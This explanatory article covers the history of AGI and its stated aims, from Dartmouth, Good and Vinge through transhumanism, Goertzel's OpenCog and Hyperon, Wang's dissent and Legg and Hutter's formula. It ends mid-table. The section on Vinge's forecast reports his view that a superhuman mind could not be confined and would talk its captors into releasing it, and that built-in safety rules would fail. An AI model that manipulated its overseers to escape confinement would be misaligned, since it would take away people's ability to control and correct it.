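# The stated goals of AGI research: transhuman minds and unbounded intelligence

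## What the terms mean and where the ambition came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human tasks. Researchers were trying to build it decades before it had that name, and several large companies now pursue it, but their stated goals differ widely. Some want a machine that can do most human work. Others want minds that exceed the human range, with no known limit, and expect humans to merge with those minds or be replaced by them. These goals have partly separate histories. In the 1950s, a scientific field set out to make machines think. In the same decade, the biologist Julian Huxley was promoting transhumanism, the view that humanity can and should outgrow its present condition.

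### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in detail. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to the collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, describe it as work that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, able to carry over to fundamentally new areas. They do not require a system to cope with every possible environment or to give the best possible answers. A single program that learned bookkeeping, then Portuguese, then lift maintenance, without its makers rebuilding it each time, would qualify. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. An example is a program that beats grandmasters at chess and can do nothing else.

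Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A petition against building it, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), the MIT professor Max Tegmark gave the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people put together. His example is more demanding than the petition's description, since a machine might beat every individual at every task and still fall short of what billions of people achieve by dividing the work. Both descriptions set a minimum level of ability but no upper limit.

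The singularity is the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable to present-day humans. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word in this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully, had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future, past which their extrapolations led only to the unknowable. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, instead uses the word for the process in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

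Transhumanism holds that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. The technologies range from modest ones, such as a drug that sharpens memory in healthy people, to extreme ones, such as uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. Bostrom (2005), one of the movement's organisers, says in his survey *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanism does not depend on the extreme technologies ever proving feasible. A person can therefore be a transhumanist without wanting AGI, and many people who want AGI are not transhumanists.

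### From Dartmouth to narrow AI

The research field began with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request dated 31 August 1955 for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics there, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

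The aim was general from the start. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal took the human mind as the thing to simulate, and its seven topics included programming a computer to use language, "neuron nets", the efficiency of calculation, and the part that randomness might play in creativity. The fifth topic was self-improvement. The proposal said that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that some schemes for doing so already existed and deserved further study. It did not say where the improvement would stop, whether machines would overtake people, or what would then happen to people.

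The 1955 Dartmouth proposal claimed only that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems in a summer, not that it could build a thinking machine in that time. The proposal did perhaps underestimate the hardware problem. It granted that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but said the main obstacle was the researchers' inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had.

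Others were already looking past human level. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, which is then better at making AI.

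Wang and Goertzel name two ambitious attempts at general intelligence that did not reach their original goals: the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon meant to simulate human thought, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Mainstream researchers grew wary of such projects and turned to domain-specific problems and single cognitive functions. Defenders of this change say it brought rigour, because researchers began to build on existing theories, base their claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence, and show relevance to real applications. Wang and Goertzel reply that the theorems and results accumulated without clear progress toward general-purpose systems, and that nobody could easily combine the fragments into such a system.

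They had set up their own programme in opposition to the mainstream, so they were not neutral historians. They also wrote before the large language models of the 2020s, which each perform many kinds of task after training on very large amounts of text. Their account still explains why a field that began with general intelligence as its aim later needed a separate term for it.

### Vinge's forecast

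By 1993 the larger ambition was found mostly outside mainstream AI. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, restated it that year at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

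Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely an easier road than pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Whichever route came first, he expected greater-than-human intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale.

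Vinge also distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are human-equivalent but run faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought even the weak kind would be impossible to confine, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release. He also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competitors would prefer an unrestricted one. He expected laws to fail for the same reason.

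Vinge's forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he was open about how it could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants had estimated that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which might leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the complex design work, and the runaway would never start. The thirty years he had allowed ended in March 2023 without the predicted event. CBS News reported in September 2026 that nobody had yet achieved superintelligence, though the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about how far off it was. The latest date Vinge expected, 2030, has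 not yet passed.

Vinge argued in the essay that even if everything goes well and people can live as long as they like, a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever. After a few thousand years, it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person, so it has to grow to go on living. The ambition to extend human life thus leads to an ambition for minds without a fixed size, which connects the history of AI to that of transhumanism.

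### Transhumanism from Huxley to the Extropians

Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, had nothing of the kind in mind. He sketched transhumanism in February 1951 as a new religion for the future and lectured on it that year, according to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. The essay that made the word known, Huxley's *Transhumanism*, came out in 1957. (Bostrom's history dates the word to a book of 1927. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) corrects this common error and points to an earlier use, by the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall in 1940.)

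Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He argued that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacities, and that humanity as a whole could transcend itself by exploring and realising the rest. He proposed doing this through education, more beautiful towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development. The essay does not mention thinking machines. He expected humans themselves to reach a form of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking Man.

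The modern movement kept the word "transhumanism" but expanded the means, with Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* adding medicine and technology, applied directly to our biological limits, to the older methods of education and cultural refinement. Max More, a British émigré in California, did most to organise the movement. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers philosophies that seek to accelerate the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". It no longer includes Huxley's idea of "man remaining man". "Boundless expansion" was among the movement's principles, and More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, listed intelligence first among the qualities that make up "extropy", which Extropians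 seek to increase. Dunér calls this later movement "transhumanism 2.0" and argues that it has more continuity with Huxley than its members usually acknowledge.

The institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its magazine. Bostrom recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and he counts Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. He took part himself, and in his 1997 post *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* he conceded to More that he had wrongly included anarcho-capitalism in the Extropian creed. The following year he founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, partly to make the movement more academically respectable.

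Some of these people went on to argue about AGI in print. By 2005 Bostrom listed himself, along with Minsky, among those who had given reasons to think that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century. Hanson later debated self-improving AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute had begun with the aim of building such an AI. Their exchange became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A shared mailing list is good evidence that people knew one another's ideas, but much weaker evidence that the ideas shaped anyone's technical work.

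### Goals, forecasts and research programmes

Arguments about AGI often confuse goals (what someone wants built), forecasts (what someone expects to happen) and research programmes (the work someone actually does). Good opened his 1965 paper with a goal: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He phrased it as a statement of fact, but he was saying that he wanted the machine built soon. The sentence gives no date or probability, so a reader could accept it and still expect nobody to succeed. It also doesn't specify what research to do next.

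In a different passage, which Vinge quotes, Good wrote that it was more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His own research was on a "subassembly" theory of the brain, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons come to act together as units. According to its table of contents, the paper spends about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the remaining fifty or so on meaning, recall and assemblies of cells.

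Each claim could be wrong even if the others are right. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so the forecast was wrong. Whether the brain theory is right depends on what neuroscientists find. Humans have survived for sixty years without the machine, which is some evidence against the opening sentence, though Good did not say what he meant by "early".

Vinge, by contrast, was forecasting the singularity and did not altogether welcome it. He admitted that he would sometimes have been more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He still recommended research, such as mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, because he thought the singularity was unavoidable and hoped to influence its starting conditions.

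### Four questions

The first of four questions that help distinguish AGI projects is what each one aims to build. The label "AGI" alone is not enough to tell. Wang and Goertzel give AGI both an engineering goal, to build practical systems with a high level of general intelligence, and a scientific goal, to understand rigorously what general intelligence is. A group might reach either goal without the other.

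"Unbounded intelligence" can mean intelligence that has no upper limit, or intelligence for which its makers have set none. The first is a claim about what is possible, and it might be false for physical or mathematical reasons. A company that plans to keep improving its systems for as long as it can is pursuing unbounded intelligence in the second sense, even if there turns out to be a natural limit.

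Humans might keep intelligent machines as tools, merge with them, or be succeeded by them as the leading form of intelligence. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought extinction possible, and the best he could ask for was that humans become their own successors. Even a technical introduction by Wang and Goertzel ends by mentioning "our human and artificial successors", without comment.

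One way to test whether the research depends on the ambition is to ask whether the work would still make sense without it. Good's subassembly theory clearly would, because a psychologist with no interest in ultraintelligent machines could have taken it up as an account of the brain. A project to build a machine whose main task is to design its own successor would be much harder to justify on other grounds.

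## The researchers who named AGI

In the 1990s, people who wanted a generally intelligent machine spoke of "strong AI", "human-level AI" or just "real AI". Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper on future weapons. About five years later, a small group of AI researchers who did not know of his paper chose the same phrase for a book about the machines they wanted to build.

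### Gubrud, Legg and the choice of a name

Gubrud wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for manufacture of goods molecule by molecule. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle in a person's place.

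Gubrud thought such machines would make war more likely. Human workers and soldiers slow an arms race because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. An automated war machine would not have these limits, and each country would fear arming second. Gubrud also expected machines to overtake people almost as soon as they equalled them, since computers need no breaks and can be copied, while a person takes twenty years to educate. He cited Vinge on the singularity, but he found superhuman technology "divided against itself" even more frightening than machines beyond human control. He proposed arms control and, eventually, an integrated international security system. He was warning about AGI, not proposing that anyone build it.

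The second group had the opposite attitude. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, was editing a collection of papers with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Both names were in use for a while. The draft chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the forthcoming book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

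Goertzel did not love the term "artificial general intelligence", but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. "Strong AI" implied that other programs were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a chess program as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers had also given it a different meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel still objected to all three words of the new term. He thought "artificial" suggested a tool, and he did not see AGI as only a tool. "Intelligence" had no agreed definition. He also wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system is better at some problems than at others. That limit leaves open how far a machine's intelligence might exceed a human's.

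### What the 2007 volume set out to build

Springer published *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) in 2007, although the contributors wrote most of it in 2002 and 2003. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin say that this body of work had no name and that they now "christen it". They say it differs from ordinary AI research in being "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term", a description that does not mention superhuman minds.

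In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel give a fuller definition. They aim for a program that can handle many kinds of hard problems across many fields, runs without outside control, and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The last requirement goes well beyond Gubrud, who wanted a name for anything that could replace a human brain at work. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted to make something with an inner life and a character.

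They then list what a system would need to roughly emulate human general intelligence. It should solve problems across domains, in the sense that a human can. It should most probably also be especially efficient in some domains, and use its general and specialised abilities together. It should learn from its surroundings, teachers and other intelligent systems, and get better at new types of problem with experience. They admit the list may be modelled too closely on people. They also say that human intelligence is "not all that general", because much of it consists of specialised circuits for vision, movement and social life. People are usually bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

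Their shorter definition, from Goertzel's earlier work, is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. It sets no upper limit, since goals and environments can always become more complex.

The editors did not impose a definition on the contributors, who had very different machines in mind.

| Contributor to the 2007 volume | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin | Novamente, which combines several kinds of AI around one body of knowledge |
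| Pei Wang | NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic for uncertain knowledge |
| Peter Voss | A network of artificial neurons that develops in stages, as children and primates do |
| Hugo de Garis | Neural circuits that evolve separately and then join to form an artificial brain |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Programs that search for better programs, including one that rewrites itself |
| Marcus Hutter | A mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent |
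| Łukasz Kaiser | A combination of program search and mathematical proof |
| Vladimir Red'ko | Populations of simple simulated creatures that evolve |
| Keith Hoyes | A mind built up from the ability to simulate changing three-dimensional scenes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A theory of intelligence in five levels, from computer code to deliberation |

Some of these researchers aimed rather low and others very high. Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence* dealt mainly with cognitive ability at "roughly animal level". Pennachin and Goertzel report Yudkowsky's view that machines able to observe and modify their own workings will be far better at improving themselves than humans are, and they agree that this is largely true of many AGI designs besides his. This is the clearest statement in their chapter that such minds might surpass the human range.

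They wrote that none of the approaches had been very successful yet, and that many of the authors must be significantly wrong, since their designs contradicted one another. Within ten years, they added, one of these designs might succeed, or AGI might arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here".

### A bad reputation

Pennachin and Goertzel said that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if its researchers were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. They replied that well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, while nothing known to science rules out AGI. Human beings are arrangements of atoms and have general intelligence, so in principle an engineer could copy the arrangement. This argument addresses whether AGI is possible, but not whether it was sensible to work on in 2007, which mainstream researchers were more likely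 to doubt.

Many mainstream researchers expected their separate results to eventually add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted it, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. For instance, a planner that expects facts in one form cannot easily use what a vision program has learned in another. The two had run into this problem with their own system, where they had to more or less reinvent most of the ideas they borrowed to make them work together.

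Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, how the community had formed. He and the futurist Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and made it free to attract the right people. There, he said, he fully realised how many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and keeping quiet for fear of harming their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. He also recalled that people he respected had called him foolish several times.

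Goertzel's account may be biased, since he told Muehlhauser that a main purpose of the campaign was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. His account also suggests that the mainstream was not uniformly hostile. *AI Magazine*, which he calls the field's mainstream periodical, published a paper on AGI by a group that included him and people from IBM, and the association behind the magazine let the conference advertise there. The epigraph to the 2007 volume is a complaint by Minsky that only a small community had concentrated on general intelligence.

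The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) gives a different account of this history. He wrote that human-level intelligence had probably attracted most researchers into AI for the first sixty years, and that their failure to get close showed only that the goal was very hard. On this view, the mainstream had not abandoned the aim, and the AGI group was impatient with the slow route to it. The two accounts are compatible, because a researcher could have entered the field to pursue human-level AI and still have kept quiet about it when applying for a grant.

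### Goertzel's cosmism

Goertzel published hopes that went far beyond engineering. By 2011 he was chairman of Humanity+, the organisation that grew out of the World Transhumanist Association. In his CV, Goertzel (2021) lists himself as chairman of Humanity+ and, at the same time, of the Artificial General Intelligence Society, the field's learned society, and the OpenCog Foundation, which supported his main AGI project.

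Goertzel gave the fullest statement of his outlook in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), a book published by Humanity+ Press and subtitled "Practical Philosophy for the Posthuman Age". He took the word "cosmism" from Russian thinkers of around 1900, among them the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In his version, everything that exists has some form of awareness, and the universe as a whole quite likely does too. *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010), a list of points from the manifesto that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, put online, summarises this view. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have since placed cosmism in a lineage that they trace to eugenics.

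The manifesto predicts minds beyond the human in a list of convictions near its start. Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist, had posted an early version to the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and extended it. The first conviction is that "humans will merge with technology, to a rapidly increasing extent", which *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) quotes from a Mormon transhumanist standpoint. Goertzel and Prisco add that some people will remain human, with many more options, while others will grow into forms of intelligence far outside the human domain. In later convictions they predict sentient AI and mind uploading, uploaded people who merge with AIs and with one another, and intelligent life that comes to steer the evolution of the cosmos.

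These are mostly forecasts, but Goertzel clearly welcomed them. In the online version of *What Is Cosmism?*, he hopes that cosmism will "help nurse us through the transition to our next phase of being". He adds that sufficiently advanced minds may find it as silly as every other human philosophy, and that this would not sadden him. He doubts whether any later version of himself would still count as the same person. So he thought humans as they are would disappear by turning into something else, rather than simply survive in better bodies, and he mentions no point at which that process should stop.

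His scholarly writing is more guarded. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey article with the same title as the book, Goertzel (2014) describes the field's goal as general intelligence comparable to, "and ultimately perhaps greater than", that of human beings.

He also wrote about making such systems benevolent. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) think a method that guarantees this is unlikely to be found, so *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* looks for ways to improve the odds, such as teaching a system ethics through rich interaction with people and keeping the early stages of recursive self-improvement slow, with much human involvement. In an interview with Muehlhauser the next year, Goertzel described the aim as raising the chance that, as AI passes the human level, the world stays "reasonably acceptable (and perhaps even awesome!)" by human values. He did not think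 the problem called for a halt. In 2024, at a summit on beneficial AGI that he helped organise in Panama, he said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, with radically superhuman AGI a few years later. His book of that year with Gabriel Axel Montes, *The Consciousness Explosion*, is a guide to what its subtitle calls the coming "Technological and Experiential Singularity".

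### From Novamente to Hyperon

The software came in three generations. The first was Novamente, the system described in the 2007 volume. Pennachin and Goertzel reported that they had completed the design and implemented about a quarter of it. A company called Biomind was already using the unfinished code to analyse data on genes and proteins. They planned to teach the finished system interactively and expected it to become an autonomous AGI "oriented toward assisting humans in collectively solving pragmatic problems".

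Goertzel's group released much of this work in 2008 as an open-source project, OpenCog, which kept the same basic idea. At its centre is the AtomSpace, a shared store of knowledge built as a large network of nodes and links. A node may stand for a thing or a concept, such as "block" or "tower", and a link for a relation between them. Each node and link has a truth value, which records how likely it is and how much evidence supports it, and an importance value, which records how much attention it deserves at the moment. Several processes read from the AtomSpace and write to it.

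An attention process comes first because the store holds far more than the system can reason about at once. It passes importance between items, rather like money, so useful items gain it and neglected ones lose it. A reasoning process then works on the important items. In classical logic, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. OpenCog's version handles cases where such statements are only mostly true. Suppose a game character has learned that 90 per cent of tall stacks are unstable, that 80 per cent of unstable things fall, and that 20 per cent of stable things fall. It can estimate the chance that a new tall stack will fall as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, even if it has never seen one fall. This calculation assumes that being a tall stack affects the chance of falling only through stability. That may be wrong, so the system keeps the estimate open to revision.

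Another process learns procedures by trying many small programs, varying the better ones and keeping what works. An action process then picks the procedure that seems most likely to serve the system's goals in the current situation.

Goertzel expects these processes to compensate for one another's weaknesses, which he calls "cognitive synergy". When reasoning faces too many possible inferences, as it soon does by itself, the attention process can narrow them down. Reasoning can in turn suggest which programs are worth trying, since program search alone wastes most of its attempts. The design depends on this synergy because no component was new or strong enough to produce general intelligence by itself.

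The demonstrations he described were much smaller than the goal. In the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), Goertzel said that his group had worked with a virtual dog that learned tricks by imitation and reward. With Hong Kong Polytechnic University, he had begun a two-year project to put an OpenCog character into a video game modelled on *Minecraft*, where everything is made of small blocks. The blocks were meant to avoid hard problems of perception so that the project could focus on planning and building. He also wanted a virtual preschool for AGI, but lacked the resources to develop a world with sand and Play-Doh.

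He proposed tests for the final goal that anyone could recognise. His 2014 survey mentions a robot that graduates from elementary school or university. He and two colleagues had also taken up the "coffee test", an idea of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). He concedes in the survey that partial progress is harder to measure. This was a serious weakness in the programme, because if the synergy appears only when enough of the parts are working, neither a poor result from an incomplete system nor a good result on a small task shows whether the design is right.

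Hyperon, the third generation, is almost a complete rewrite. Goertzel and a large group of colleagues described it in 2023 in *OpenCog Hyperon: A Framework for AGI at the Human Level and Beyond*. Hyperon keeps the shared store and the interacting processes and adds a new programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are entries in the store, so one program can inspect and rewrite another, or itself. The group also plans to run Hyperon on the decentralised network of SingularityNET, a company that Goertzel heads. They discuss self-improvement as a prospect for the system, not as something it has done.

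By 2026 the programs that could handle the widest range of tasks were large language models, which the leading companies had developed by a different route, as very large neural networks. Whether or not those count as AGI, they are much closer to it than anything Goertzel's group had shown with the virtual dog or the block world. One contributor to the 2007 volume, Kaiser, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design they use.

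### Pei Wang's dissent

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, helped found the AGI community and ran its journal. He agreed with Goertzel that mainstream AI had gone in the wrong direction. *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, a position paper he wrote with Steunebrink and Thórisson around 2014, calls AGI a return to the original goal of building general-purpose "minds" instead of special-purpose "tools". But Wang's idea of a mind leads away from superintelligence.

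Pennachin and Goertzel summarise Wang's definition of intelligence as the ability to work and adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power and storage. New tasks can reach it at any time, each with a deadline, so it must often act before it is ready. It has to make guesses that later evidence may overturn, accept new knowledge even when it conflicts with the old, and reorganise its memory based on experience. A program with a fixed procedure for every problem in its field does not meet the definition, however good its answers are.

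Pennachin and Goertzel point out that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is not intelligent by Wang's definition because it assumes unlimited computing power, even though it can solve any problem at least as well as any finite machine. They found this unintuitive. As a compromise, they proposed a separate quality, "efficient intelligence", for achieving intelligence with severely limited resources. A program that scores 500 on a hypothetical computer IQ test while running on 5,000 machines would have a higher intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but a lower efficient intelligence.

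Under the editors' definition, more computing power can increase intelligence, so it is natural to ask how far it can go. Wang's definition sets no maximum either, since a bigger machine will face bigger problems and still be short of time. But under his definition, unlimited resources would remove the need for intelligence rather than make it unlimited.

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty say they think it is possible to build a computer system that follows the same laws of thought as the human mind. The system would lack a human body and human experience, so it would not behave exactly like a person or be smarter than humans at every task. They also argue that people could build it only once they understood reasonably well how intelligence works, so its behaviour would remain understandable and predictable in principle.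 In their view, a successful AGI need not lead to a singularity.

The first argument is the stronger of the two. It is hard to see why a machine without hunger, childhood or a family should surpass people at everything that depends on having them, although it might learn a good deal from what people have written. But the argument does not rule out a machine that surpasses people at most things, including AI research, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that. The second argument has held up less well. Engineers built large language models without first working out a theory of intelligence, and they still cannot explain much of what those systems do. Wang could consistently reply that such systems are not AGI in his sense, but that would protect his conclusion only for the kind of machine he has defined, and people who fear losing control of AI worry about other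 kinds too.

### Open-ended intelligence

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, disagreed with both definitions. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2017) they objected that AGI researchers treat intelligence as competence at solving problems or achieving goals that somebody has specified beforehand. They wanted to explain how agents come to have goals at all. An infant, for example, gradually distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its dealings with the world, finds that some things matter to it, and so acquires problems to solve. Weinbaum and Veitas call this process "open-ended intelligence", and they extend the term to any network of interacting parts that organises itself, including a society.

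Intelligence in this sense has no limit because it has no fixed endpoint. An open-ended process may be slow or weak, and may never exceed human ability at anything. A system that rapidly improves at a fixed goal may have no upper limit, but it is not open-ended if its goal never changes. "Unbounded" intelligence can therefore mean open-ended intelligence, as well as intelligence with no upper limit or intelligence whose makers have set no limit.

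The idea is hard to engineer. If a system forms its own problems, nobody can say in advance what it should achieve, so there is no obvious way to test its success or keep it useful. Weinbaum and Veitas offered a theoretical approach and left open how to build a machine based on it. Goertzel had told Muehlhauser in 2013 that Weinbaum and his colleagues had valuable things to say about AI and human extinction, and that they would not be comfortable with a field defined around self-improving machines.

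### Whether the engineering needed the cosmic aims

When Dambrot asked Goertzel how his AGI work was connected with transhumanism, he said that from one point of view AGI is a "purely technical and engineering pursuit", which he and a few others could carry on locked in a basement, but that in practice the two were closely linked. The man who ran the Hong Kong laboratory was also organising a Humanity+ conference with him, and they hoped the conference would bring in partners and money for OpenCog. Goertzel had met a collaborator in his genetics work at an immortality conference in 2005. He added that some very solid AGI researchers had no connection to transhumanism.

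The design supports the first half of his answer. The AtomSpace, the reasoning rules and the search for programs do not depend on a belief in uploading or a conscious universe, and a firm with no interest in either could use the code on genetic data. Wang worked in the same community on the same broad problem while denying that it would lead to a singularity. Hyperon's ability to rewrite its own programs comes closest to an exception, since an advocate of recursive self-improvement would certainly want it. But a system that has to learn skills its makers didn't foresee also needs some way to write programs, even if it never gets past the level of a schoolchild.

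An ambition more modest than cosmism did shape the engineering. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted to build a whole mind, which was also the Dartmouth aim, so they combined many methods in one system. A group content with good specialised programs would not have taken on the extra work.

The cosmic aims had more effect on who took part. Klein's main interest was human immortality, and Goertzel won him over by arguing that an AGI could solve the biological problems of ageing. Goertzel has said he would not have thought of running conferences without Klein, who also paid for much of the first workshop himself.

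## Unlimited intelligence as mathematics

Pennachin and Goertzel's verbal definition of intelligence set no maximum. Shane Legg, who had suggested the title of their book, and Marcus Hutter, who had contributed its chapter on an ideal agent, wanted a definition exact enough to calculate with. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula that applies to any machine, animal or person. The formula implies that intelligence has a maximum, but no computer can reach it.

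### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to a single definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever responds. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. This framework, called reinforcement learning, was already widely used.

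The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

In words, an agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2 to the power of minus the environment's complexity, times the reward that the agent can expect there. The parts are:

- Υ(π) is the score of the agent π. An agent here is a rule that picks the next action, or gives the probability of each action, from everything that has happened so far.
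- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose responses (or the odds of each response) a computer program could calculate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The definition admits only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the "reference machine" that runs the program, which amounts to a choice of programming language.

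A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on this measure because simple environments have the most weight.

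Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits. A generalist does well in the two simpler ones, while a specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and poorly in the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Generalist's points | Specialist's reward | Specialist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
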